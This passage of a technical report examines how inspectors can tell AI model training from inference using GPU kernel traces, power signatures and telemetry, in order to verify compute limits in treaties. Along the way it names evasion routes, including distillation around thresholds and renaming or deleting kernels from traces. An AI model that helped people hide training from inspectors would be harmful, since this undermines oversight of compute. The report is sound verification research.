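According to Kundu and colleagues, the intermediate results that training keeps are a critical bottleneck for large models. In Llama 3 8B, two multiplications in each layer expand every token's vector to 14,336 numbers. For 8,192 tokens in a 16-bit format, their outputs take about 470 MB per layer, or 15 GB over 32 layers. A training run that kept them all would use steadily more memory during the forward pass and release it during the backward pass. A server can reuse the same memory for every layer. A trace shows the rise in memory use only if the profiler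 recorded allocations, and recomputing the outputs instead of keeping them would flatten it.

Both training and ordinary serving can produce a summary of attention scores as an extra output. FlashAttention saves this summary for the backward pass, and vLLM's extend route uses the same kind of summary to merge segments of a long prompt. The output is therefore not proof of training.

The number of tokens per pass is also an unreliable way to tell prefill from training. Training normally packs text into batches of a fixed size, while users send prompts of all lengths. But a server that uses chunked prefill limits the tokens per pass, to 16,384 in vLLM's AMD benchmarks, and a long queue of prompts can fill every pass to that limit, making the batches as uniform as in training. Large batches don't rule out serving either. AMD's Llama 4 tutorial sets the limit at 320,000 tokens, so all 128,000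 prompt tokens in its benchmark could fit in one pass. Attention with more keys than queries is better evidence of serving, because it indicates that earlier tokens came from a cache, but a server that prefills each prompt in one piece won't produce it.

A longer trace can settle many of these cases, because a training run must follow its forward pass with a backward pass. In the Llama trace from Jassani and colleagues, each step lasted 28 seconds, and the forward pass probably took about a quarter of that, or 7 seconds. A two-second trace started at random would have about an 18% chance of falling entirely within the forward pass, where it could look much like prefill. A trace longer than 7 seconds would include some recomputation or backward work.

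## Workloads that show both sets of kernels, or neither

Pretraining runs a backward pass after every forward pass, but other kinds of training don't always. Reinforcement learning can spend most of its time generating text on serving software, and some fine-tuning methods never run a backward pass.

### The argument from absence

An inspector who finds no backward kernels in a trace may conclude that nobody was training a model. That conclusion rests on four premises:

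1. Training changes a model's weights.
2. Developers use backpropagation to compute large-scale weight changes.
3. Backpropagation leaves recognizable kernels, such as weight-gradient GEMMs and backward attention.
4. The trace covers all the relevant GPUs and times.

If all four are true, and only then, a trace without those kernels shows that no training took place. The fourth is hard to satisfy even when everyone cooperates. Ansari points out that cloud providers' records cover only their own machines, so they omit hardware that developers own and can't be used to total work split among several providers. Traces collected one provider at a time would have the same gaps.

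Showing that training took place requires much less evidence than ruling it out. Serving rarely uses weight-gradient GEMMs or optimizer kernels, so finding both on one GPU for one second is good evidence of training, regardless of what the other GPUs were doing. The exceptions are gradients computed without a lasting update and test-time training, in which a server adjusts some weights while it processes a prompt.

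| Workload | Premise it tests | Cache writes and decode | Backward kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 4: the trace covers everything | Yes, during rollouts | Yes, during updates |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 3: the kernels are recognizable | No | Yes, with very small weight gradients |
| Generating text for distillation | 1: training changes weights | Yes | No |
| Scoring text for distillation | 1: training changes weights | Not needed | No |
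| MeZO, computing a loss on given text | 2: developers use backpropagation | Not needed | No |
| Evolution strategies, rewarding generated answers | 2: developers use backpropagation | Yes | No |
| Test-time training | 1: training changes weights | Yes | In some versions |

### Reinforcement learning

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning (RL) as a loop in which the model answers a batch of prompts (the rollout), a program or another model scores the answers, and a trainer updates the weights. The updated model then answers the next batch.

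In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each prompt several times. The trainer compares each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + ε)

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. The backward pass then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though the GPUs have generated all four answers.

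| Phase | Expected GPU activity |
|---|---|
| Rollout | Prefill, decode, cache writes, sampling |
| Reward | A forward pass if a reward model scores the answers, or nothing if a program on the CPU does |
| Token probabilities | Forward passes by the trainer and sometimes by a fixed reference model |
| Update | Forward and backward passes, gradient reduction, optimizer |
| Weight transfer | Memory copies or collectives |

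The reward phase can produce neither set of distinctive kernels. According to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), reward models run only a forward pass, generate no text, and account for a negligible part of each step.

Rollouts usually take the largest part. *SortedRL* (2026), *RollPacker* (2025), *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) and the survey by Gholipour and colleagues all give figures.

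| Source | Setting | Share of time spent on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Answers of typical production length | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Longer chains of reasoning | 58% |
| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 70% (of computing resources) |
| *RollPacker* | A language model judges the answers | 71% |
| He and colleagues | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
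| He and colleagues | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| He and colleagues | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

The share rises with answer length because decode generates tokens one at a time, while the trainer processes a whole answer in parallel. It can also rise during a run as answers get longer. In one run that He and colleagues monitored, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 steps.

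Rollouts account for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the trainer uses each answer once, rollouts account for about a quarter of the operations. An agreement that limits FLOP would have to specify whether rollouts count towards the training run.

Early RL systems such as veRL and OpenRLHF run rollouts and training on the same GPUs, which alternate between the two. A trace of a full step would contain cache writes and sampling, followed by weight-gradient GEMMs and an optimizer step. A short trace could easily miss the training kernels. *SortedRL* reports that one rollout phase of a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. If rollouts take 18 minutes of a 20-minute step, a one-minute trace started at random has a 15% chance of including any of the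 other two minutes.

A trace with both sets of kernels could also come from a server that shares its GPU with an unrelated fine-tuning job. In RL, the two sets should alternate, and the trainer should process roughly as many tokens as the engine has just generated.

Newer systems often run rollouts and updates on separate GPUs, so no single GPU's trace shows both sets of kernels. If rollouts were 85% of the work and a developer divided the GPUs in proportion, an inspector who picked one GPU at random would have a 15% chance of picking one that runs updates. An inspector who picked ten would have about an 80% chance of including at least one.

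A rollout GPU differs from an ordinary server in a few ways that a trace could record, most clearly in that it regularly loads new weights. In He and colleagues' system, the trainers send updated weights to the rollout machines' host memory, and the rollout GPUs load them before each step. For a 32-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, that means loading 64 GB for each copy of the model. A server that switches between models also loads weights, but it wouldn't normally reload arrays of the same shapes every 20 minutes.

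Two weaker clues come from how RL systems handle batches. Answers vary widely in length, and in the simplest systems the next batch can't start until the longest answer is finished. He et al. found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. The number of rows in the decode GEMMs should fall as answers finish, then jump when a new batch begins, though any large offline generation job could produce the same pattern. AReaL, an RL system that doesn't wait for whole batches, interrupts unfinished answers when new weights arrive and recomputes their KV cache. This would add a burst of prefill over already generated text right after a weight load.

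RL weakens the absence of backward attention as evidence against training far more than it weakens its presence as evidence for training. In the earlier hypothetical example, not finding backward attention lowered the probability of training from 10% to 0.6%. If half of the training GPUs were running rollouts, not finding it would lower the probability only to about 5.6%. Finding it would still raise the probability to about 84%, compared with 91% before.

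### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside each one. With the notation used earlier for a linear layer, the forward pass becomes

Y = XW + (XA)B

If W is K × N, then A is K × r and B is r × N, where the rank r is a small number such as 16. W needs no gradient, so the backward pass skips the full-size weight-gradient GEMM and computes two much smaller gradients:

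```
dA = Xᵀ·(dY·Bᵀ)
dB = (XA)ᵀ·dY
```

For the 4,096 × 12,288 layer in NVIDIA's example, with 15,872 tokens and a rank of 16, the sizes are as follows:

| Gradient | Output | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| dW, in full training only | 4,096 × 12,288 | 1.6 trillion |
| dA | 4,096 × 16 | 2.1 billion |
| dB | 16 × 12,288 | 6.2 billion |

Both small GEMMs still sum over tokens, and their outputs have the shapes of A and B, which appear as inputs in the forward pass. The shape test for weight gradients still works, but an inspector has to look for much smaller matrices. Together, the two GEMMs perform about 0.5% as many operations as the one they replace. Their share of GPU time would be larger, because they read all of X and dY but do very little arithmetic.

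LoRA also reduces the optimizer's memory traffic. Rank-16 adapters in every linear layer of Llama 3 8B add about 42 million weights, so a fused 32-bit Adam update moves about 1.2 GB, compared with 225 GB for full fine-tuning. At an H100's peak memory bandwidth, the LoRA update takes 0.35 milliseconds.

LoRA removes the training kernels that are easiest to find, but other recognizable ones remain. The gradient still has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters, so backward attention and full-size dX multiplications still run, except in layers below the lowest adapter. The thin forward multiplications, XA and (XA)B, are poor evidence of training because servers such as vLLM also run models with LoRA adapters attached.

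Zhang and colleagues found that eight consumer GPUs with 24 GB of memory each could fine-tune Llama2-70B at around 200 tokens per second by combining low-rank adapters (LoRA) with other memory-saving methods. LoRA doesn't compute the full weight gradients, so each token takes about four operations per parameter instead of six. At that rate, the machine would need more than five years to reach 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Missing a single LoRA run would rarely matter for an agreement with limits that high, but it would matter more under a rule against changing a particular model at all.

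### Generating and scoring data for distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights don't change, so a trace of its GPUs would correctly indicate inference even though the work is part of making a new model.

In distillation, a teacher model that generates text for the student to learn from runs the usual serving kernels. The teacher can also score existing text by computing the probability of every possible next token at each position. Scoring takes one forward pass and needs neither a KV cache nor sampling. The output layer produces a row of logits for every token, which is otherwise a sign of training. A scoring job therefore looks like the forward pass of training, and an inspector would need a long trace to be sure that no backward pass followed.

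In distillation, the teacher can use more compute than the student. Generating 10 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on those tokens once takes about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a third as much. An inspector who counted only workloads that run backward kernels would miss about three-quarters of the total compute.

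RL rollouts can serve as training data too. Developers usually discard them after each update, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a second record of what the model learned, alongside its final weights. Someone who kept the rollouts could later use them to train another model on other GPUs.

Whether the teacher's work counts as training depends on the wording of the rule. Generating text doesn't by itself optimize any parameters, so it falls outside the definition in Scher and colleagues' treaty. A regulator could still count the teacher's compute towards the student's run. Ansari names distillation as one way around compute thresholds. The same kernels run whether the text goes to a customer or into a training set, so an inspector couldn't detect distillation from the teacher's kernel trace and would have to find out where the text went.

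### Training without a backward pass

Zeroth-order methods train a model using only the values of its loss or reward. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, introduced one called MeZO. It shifts all the weights θ slightly in a random direction ξ, measures the loss, shifts them the opposite way and measures the loss again. *GRZO* (2026) gives the update as

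```
ℓ₊ = L(θ + μ·ξ)
ℓ₋ = L(θ − μ·ξ)
θ  ← θ − α · (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋) / (2μ) · ξ
```

L is the loss on a batch of text, μ is the size of the shift and α is the learning rate. If μ is 0.001 and the two losses are 2.3004 and 2.3000, the slope along ξ is 0.0004 / 0.002 = 0.2. The loss rises in that direction, so the update moves the weights a little the other way. One random direction gives very little information about the full gradient, but the method uses a new direction at every step.

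MeZO needs only as much memory as inference. *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that full fine-tuning of the 13-billion-parameter OPT model with Adam takes twelve times as much memory as inference. Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO achieves results comparable to backpropagation on several tasks while cutting GPU-hours by up to half, but the 2024 paper found a notable gap when the training examples weren't phrased as prompts.

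Developers have also used MeZO on fairly large models. *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024) includes tests on OPT-66B. MeZO raised the model's score on classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 57.5 to 92.0. Putting examples in the prompt raised it to 89.3, so most of the gain was available without training.

A trace of MeZO would contain pairs of forward passes over the same batch, each ending in a loss calculation, with no backward attention or gradient GEMMs. It would also contain kernels that change the weights. To save memory, MeZO regenerates ξ from a random seed and modifies the weights in place. A straightforward version goes over every weight four times per step to add the shift, reverse it, restore the original values and apply the update. For Llama 3 8B in a 16-bit format, this moves at least 128 GB, which takes about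 38 milliseconds on an H100. An inspector would have a good chance of finding MeZO by looking for random-number and elementwise kernels that work repeatedly on weight-shaped arrays.

Evolution strategies use the same idea with a larger group of random shifts, called a population. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters using populations of only 30. Their update is

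θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σₙ Zₙ·εₙ

N is the population size, εₙ is the random noise added to the weights for member n, and Zₙ is that member's reward, rescaled so that the population's average is zero. Zₙ is positive for noise that led to better answers than average and negative for noise that led to worse ones. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, Llama 3.1 8B went from 8.1% to 61.2% accuracy. The best RL method tested reached 51.3%.

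Each member of the population generates answers, so the trace would contain ordinary decode kernels. The GPU would add noise to every layer's weights before each member generates its answers and subtract it afterward. With a population of 30, adding the noise, removing it and applying the update take 90 passes over the weights per iteration. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is at least 0.9 seconds of memory traffic on one H100. This is probably a small part of the iteration, which also includes generating 30 sets of answers.

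*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reduced this overhead with a method called EGGROLL. Each member's noise is the product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA, so thousands of members can share one large multiplication by the original weights. The method reached up to 91% of plain inference throughput. The GPUs exchange only each member's score and rebuild the noise from shared random seeds, so the workload has no gradient reduction to detect.

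With rank-1 noise, EGGROLL's update adds up all the population members' contributions to a layer in one GEMM. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 12,288 outputs and a population of 8,192, it multiplies a 12,288 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 4,096 matrix. The output has the shape of the weights, like a weight gradient, but the sum runs over members of the population instead of tokens. The shape test would probably catch this GEMM if the inspector didn't require the summed dimension to match the token count. The GEMM runs only once per update, so a short trace could miss it, just as it could miss an optimizer step.

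Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours, which raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. For a 7-billion-parameter model they used 128 GPUs, and they report the duration as 12 hours in one place and 24 in another. If each GPU matched the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, the 7-billion-parameter run would have used between about 6 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the treaty's lower threshold. They also used EGGROLL to distill a 7-billion-parameter model into an 8-bit version of itself, so neither teacher nor student needed a backward pass.

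Fine-tuning with these methods now takes a similar amount of GPU time to RL. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates 4.29 GPU-hours per update for evolution strategies and 4.91 for GRPO on the same hardware. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) halved the number of evaluations EGGROLL needs per random direction. They tested their version in fourteen fine-tuning settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Given the same time, it did significantly better than the original in eleven settings and significantly worse in none.

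Pretraining is much harder without gradients. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, give the expected squared error of the estimated gradient, relative to the squared size of the true one, as approximately

error = (d − 1) / n

Here d is the number of weights and n is the number of random directions tried per step. With the 8.03 billion weights of Llama 3 8B and 64 directions, the error is about 125 million. Reducing it to 1 would take 8 billion directions with two forward passes each, while backpropagation computes the exact gradient for the batch with extra compute equal to about two forward passes. A larger model needs more directions for the same error, and each forward pass takes more compute, so compute per step grows with the square of model size.

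Chaubard and colleagues used an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours to study models of around 8 million parameters, although they cite another group that pretrained GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million. Scaling from 8.44 million parameters to Llama 3 8B at the same accuracy would multiply the compute per step by about 900,000. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a tiny language model without backpropagation. It slightly outperformed one trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

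Fine-tuning seems to avoid this problem because a pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs. Malladi and colleagues credit good pretraining and suitable prompts, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions in the space of weights may matter. *ESSA* (2025), which evolves only a small set of numbers within LoRA adapters, states that it isn't a method for pretraining from scratch. It is therefore still safe to assume that developers use backpropagation for large pretraining runs, but no longer safe to assume so for fine-tuning.

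A run without a full backward pass may still contain some standard training kernels. Chaubard and colleagues use Adam-style running averages, which need an optimizer update. The first stage of their method also computes an exact gradient for the output layer alone, and this would normally require one weight-gradient GEMM.

### Test-time training

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces test-time training with a simple model that tries to predict each token of the prompt and takes a gradient step after each attempt:

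Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η · ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

ℓₜ is the loss on token t and η is the learning rate. By the end of the prompt, the weights hold information about the text, much as a KV cache would.

Other versions of test-time training update fewer weights or avoid the gradient step. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates only the last matrix of each feed-forward block, once per chunk of tokens. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) computes its update directly from the results of a single forward pass, so a server using it would need no backward pass.

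Test-time training is also a problem for the argument from presence, because a server that adapts its weights by gradient descent could run real weight-gradient GEMMs alongside its cache writes. These GEMMs should still differ from those of ordinary training, which combines the whole batch into one update. Each user's text needs its own version of the adapted weights, so the server would compute a separate update for each sequence.

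Storing a separate version of the weights for each sequence also takes up memory. In Llama 3 8B, the last feed-forward matrix of each layer takes 117 MB in a 16-bit format. If a server adapted that matrix in all 32 layers, each sequence would need 3.8 GB, as much as the KV cache for about 28,700 tokens.

Whether these workloads count as training depends on what counts as a weight. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast weights, which belong to one sequence and change as the model processes it, from slow weights, which come from pretraining and stay fixed. It groups test-time training with models such as RWKV-7, which store earlier text in a matrix that they update at every token. If every fast-weight update counted as training, ordinary serving of RWKV-7 would also count.

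A rule could instead depend on whether the update outlasts the sequence. Adapted weights work like a cache if the server discards them when the conversation ends, but if it keeps them and uses them for other people's requests, the model has changed. An inspector would have to follow the adapted weights past the end of a request to tell these cases apart, for example by checking whether the server restores the original weights before it starts the next request.

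## How well measured traces separate training from inference

No published study appears to have measured how accurately kernel or operator names alone separate training from serving. The evidence is indirect, since some researchers have used kernel names for a different task and others have separated training from inference using signals that contain no names.

### Names as fingerprints

In the nearest study, *InferNet*, Anwar, Weiss and colleagues (2023) used kernel names to identify which of 90 neural network designs a GPU was running. They ran pre-trained vision and language models on two NVIDIA GPUs and collected kernel names and times, along with system readings such as power use. The profiles contained only totals, not the order in which kernels ran. A classifier still identified the design every time, and almost every time with only the three most useful kernel features.

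This works because the software launches different kernels for different types and sizes of layer. But the choice of kernel also depends on the GPU, and accuracy across GPUs was only 75%, though guessing among 90 designs would be right about 1% of the time.

Telling training from serving should be easier, since there are only two classes and one of them normally has a backward pass. Anwar and colleagues didn't test this. Their classifier chose among designs that were all known in advance, but an inspector could come across a training method that nobody has profiled.

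Researchers are starting to collect the data needed to test directly how well traces separate training from inference. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of operator and kernel traces, each labeled as training or inference. Anyone can submit a program that computes a number from a trace, and the maintainers run it on every compatible trace. A researcher could submit a training detector this way without collecting a new dataset. Researchers can download the raw traces for a workload only if they contribute a trace of the same workload.

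Such a test could easily produce a misleadingly high score. The collection includes training runs from TorchTitan and inference runs from vLLM and SGLang, so a classifier could do very well just by learning the `vllm::` prefix. A convincing test would hold out whole frameworks and include software that runs the same model for both training and inference.

### Driver calls and hardware counters

*Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF* (Gogela, 2025) describes a method that distinguishes training, inference and cryptocurrency mining by recording which functions in NVIDIA's driver a program calls, how often and when. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system, so the workload needs no changes. The abstract reports high accuracy but gives no figure. The method is weak evidence about whether kernel names can distinguish these workloads, because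 programs normally send kernels to an NVIDIA GPU without calling this driver each time. The fingerprint probably depends more on events such as memory allocation.

Hardware counters are closer to individual kernels, measuring quantities such as how many bytes a kernel loads and how much arithmetic it performs. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check the size of a model during inference. Its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains tests on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. The program appears to search for a model that is smaller than the provider's claimed minimum size but would also fit the counters. The tests set the claimed minimum to 0.75 or 1.25 times the true size, and the program should find a smaller model only when it is 1.25 times. The repository describes no test that compares inference with training.

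The same counters might still help an inspector identify training when a trace lacks shapes. In NVIDIA's example of a 4,096 × 12,288 layer, the forward GEMM writes about 390 MB in a 16-bit format, while the weight-gradient GEMM writes about 101 MB. Both perform the same amount of arithmetic, but a counter for bytes written could distinguish them.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that Wave identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, using 24 counters per kernel. Rahman and Tajdari describe the classes as families of inference workloads, so the figure doesn't measure how well Wave separates training from inference. They also report an overhead of 1,200–5,300%, so the workload took 13 to 54 times as long. The repository's description gives neither figure, so both rest on their account. If the overhead is right, an inspector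 could use these counters on a few passes but couldn't leave them running on a busy server.

### Telemetry and power

The studies that compare training with inference use coarser signals. Rahman and Tajdari read nine measurements per second from NVML, NVIDIA's management library, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the power use of a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

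| Study | Classes | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training; everything else | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training; inference; non-AI work | 930 five-second recordings on one GPU | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Training; a declared inference workload | Simulated power, sampled at least twice a second | At least 96% of training runs detected, with a 1% false-alarm rate |

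Accuracy depends partly on the mix of workloads in the test. About 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were training, so labeling every run as training would be about 62% accurate. The error rates are more useful. Their classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, a likelihood ratio of about 32. If one in ten GPUs at a site were training, about 78% of the flagged GPUs would be training, compared with about 0.1% of the unflagged GPUs.

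The classifier also needed examples from similar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one data-centre GPU model and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%. Classifiers trained on consumer GPUs often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on language models excluded from its training data. They measured each of their 17 models, which had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, during inference, full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning and training with gradient accumulation. The probe took 10 million samples per second, but most of the useful information was at frequencies below about 20 kHz. Keeping only one sample in 256 hardly affected the result, so a much simpler recorder might be enough.

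Kimpson and colleagues' method detects training by its repeating steps. In a large synchronous run, thousands of GPUs go through each step together, so the whole site's power use can rise and fall with every step. Because the length of a step drifts, the method tracks it with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of hidden values behind noisy measurements. On simulated power data, the method's detection rate came within 0.04 of the theoretical best for the same false-alarm rate. The method still needs testing at a real site.

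In the two studies with real measurements, the ordinary training runs were mainly supervised training and fine-tuning. The accuracy these studies report may not carry over to reinforcement learning or to methods without a backward pass. Ansari expects that training and inference may become harder to separate as they converge. Accuracy can also fall when an operator deliberately disguises the work.

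### The optimizer's power signature

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update distinguishes training most clearly. Power dips briefly during the update because memory bandwidth limits it. They also wrote a separate rule to detect this dip and set its threshold so that it would flag none of the ordinary inference or non-AI recordings.

An inspector could use the dip to cross-check a kernel trace. A developer can rename an optimizer kernel or delete it from the trace, but the GPU still has to move the weights and running averages through memory. If a probe recorded such a dip every few seconds and the trace contained no weight updates, the inspector would have good reason to ask what the GPU was doing at those moments.

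In a kernel trace, the weight-gradient GEMM is still a better kernel to look for than the optimizer, because it takes far more GPU time and usually has a recognizable shape. A short trace can easily miss the optimizer. The optimizer does stand out in a power recording that includes it, whereas the weight-gradient GEMM is harder to identify there because the recording doesn't show shapes and the kernel probably draws about as much power as the forward GEMM.

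Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's dataset included a weight update. They chose the number of accumulated batches so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds, and made the batches smaller where necessary. Large runs can go much longer between updates, as in the Llama trace with 28-second steps, so a five-second recording could miss the update. The 97% accuracy doesn't cover such recordings.

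Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that a classifier can sometimes separate training from inference without detecting the optimizer update. With one reading per second, an update lasting tens of milliseconds would hardly register, yet accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second ones. Their classifier probably relied more on differences in average power, in utilization and in how both varied over time.

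The dip may also look different in larger runs. A 32-bit Adam update of Llama 3 8B would take at least 47 milliseconds on one H200, but only about 6 milliseconds if eight GPUs shared the work. Muon's matrix multiplications would keep the arithmetic units busy, so part of its update might not produce a dip.

### Comparing a GPU with its declared work

An inspector can also look for departures from permitted work rather than for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200's current during decode, prefill and idle time, then fitted an isolation forest to those recordings alone. An isolation forest splits the data at random many times and gives high scores to points that are easy to separate from the rest. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of permitted work.

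The model flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, although it was fitted without any examples of training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. When Kimpson required three flags in five consecutive windows before raising an alarm, there was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These figures come from a small model with 168 million parameters and cover only training windows that contained a complete optimizer step. Kimpson used an H200 NVL hosted by Amodo, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, so the two studies provide little evidence about how well their methods work on other hardware.

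A flag in this system means that the current doesn't resemble the declared work, which doesn't necessarily mean that training is taking place. When Kimpson fitted the model without prefill, it flagged every prefill window. An inspector would still have to find out what caused each flag.

The check also depends on good reference recordings. In one test, Kimpson fitted the model to decode alone but set the threshold using both decode and idle recordings. The model fit idle so poorly that the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes on the test day and raised no alarms on permitted work, so nothing in its output would have revealed the mistake. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor on known training, where the faulty version flagged 0.17% of windows and the working version flagged all of them.

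An inspector could apply the same method to kernel traces by recording the kernel names and shapes of a declared workload and then looking for new ones. Alarms would be easier to interpret than those based on changes in current, because a new kernel named `_attn_bwd_preprocess` points to a backward pass. But a routine software update could also introduce many new names, so the inspector would have to update the reference recordings often.

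### The cost of recording kernels

Reading NVML doesn't measurably slow the GPU, according to Rahman and Tajdari, but kernel tracing usually does. The vLLM project says profiling significantly slows inference and tells ordinary users never to turn it on. It describes Nsight Systems, an NVIDIA profiler, as having low overhead and PyTorch's profiler as having medium overhead, but gives no percentages.

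In *ARGUS*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead while training a Tencent language model. They compared the two profilers with their own system, also called ARGUS, which continuously records each kernel's name, start time, duration and queue.

| Recording method | Effect on training | Data per GPU per step |
|---|---|---|
| ARGUS, kernels only | Steps took about 1–2% longer | 10 MB |
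| PyTorch's profiler | Steps took 20–44% longer, and the run eventually ran out of memory | 49 MB |
| Nsight Systems | The run failed | 64 MB |

With Nsight Systems, the run on eight GPUs produced invalid numbers at the tenth step, and the run on 32 GPUs stopped responding. Neither problem occurred without the profiler. But Zhou and colleagues left all the tools on throughout training, so a short trace might still work.

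Continuous recording of kernel names would solve the problem of short traces that miss the optimizer. Tencent has run ARGUS for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs, which suggests that this is practical for large training runs. The main difficulty is the amount of data, since 10 MB per step at 15 steps per minute comes to 216 GB per GPU per day. ARGUS reduces this to a compact trace of about 9 GB and produces a summary of about 58 MB, which gives the number of calls and the typical and longest durations for each kernel.

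The summary would still let an inspector find backward attention or a fused optimizer by name and see from the call counts how often each ran. The inspector would need the compact trace to see the order of events, which the summary would not preserve. Neither version includes tensor shapes, so an inspector couldn't identify weight-gradient GEMMs by shape from either one.

Zhou and colleagues measured the 1–2% overhead only for training, and they plan to extend ARGUS to inference serving. The overhead could be higher for inference, because decode runs long series of very short kernels and ARGUS must record each one.
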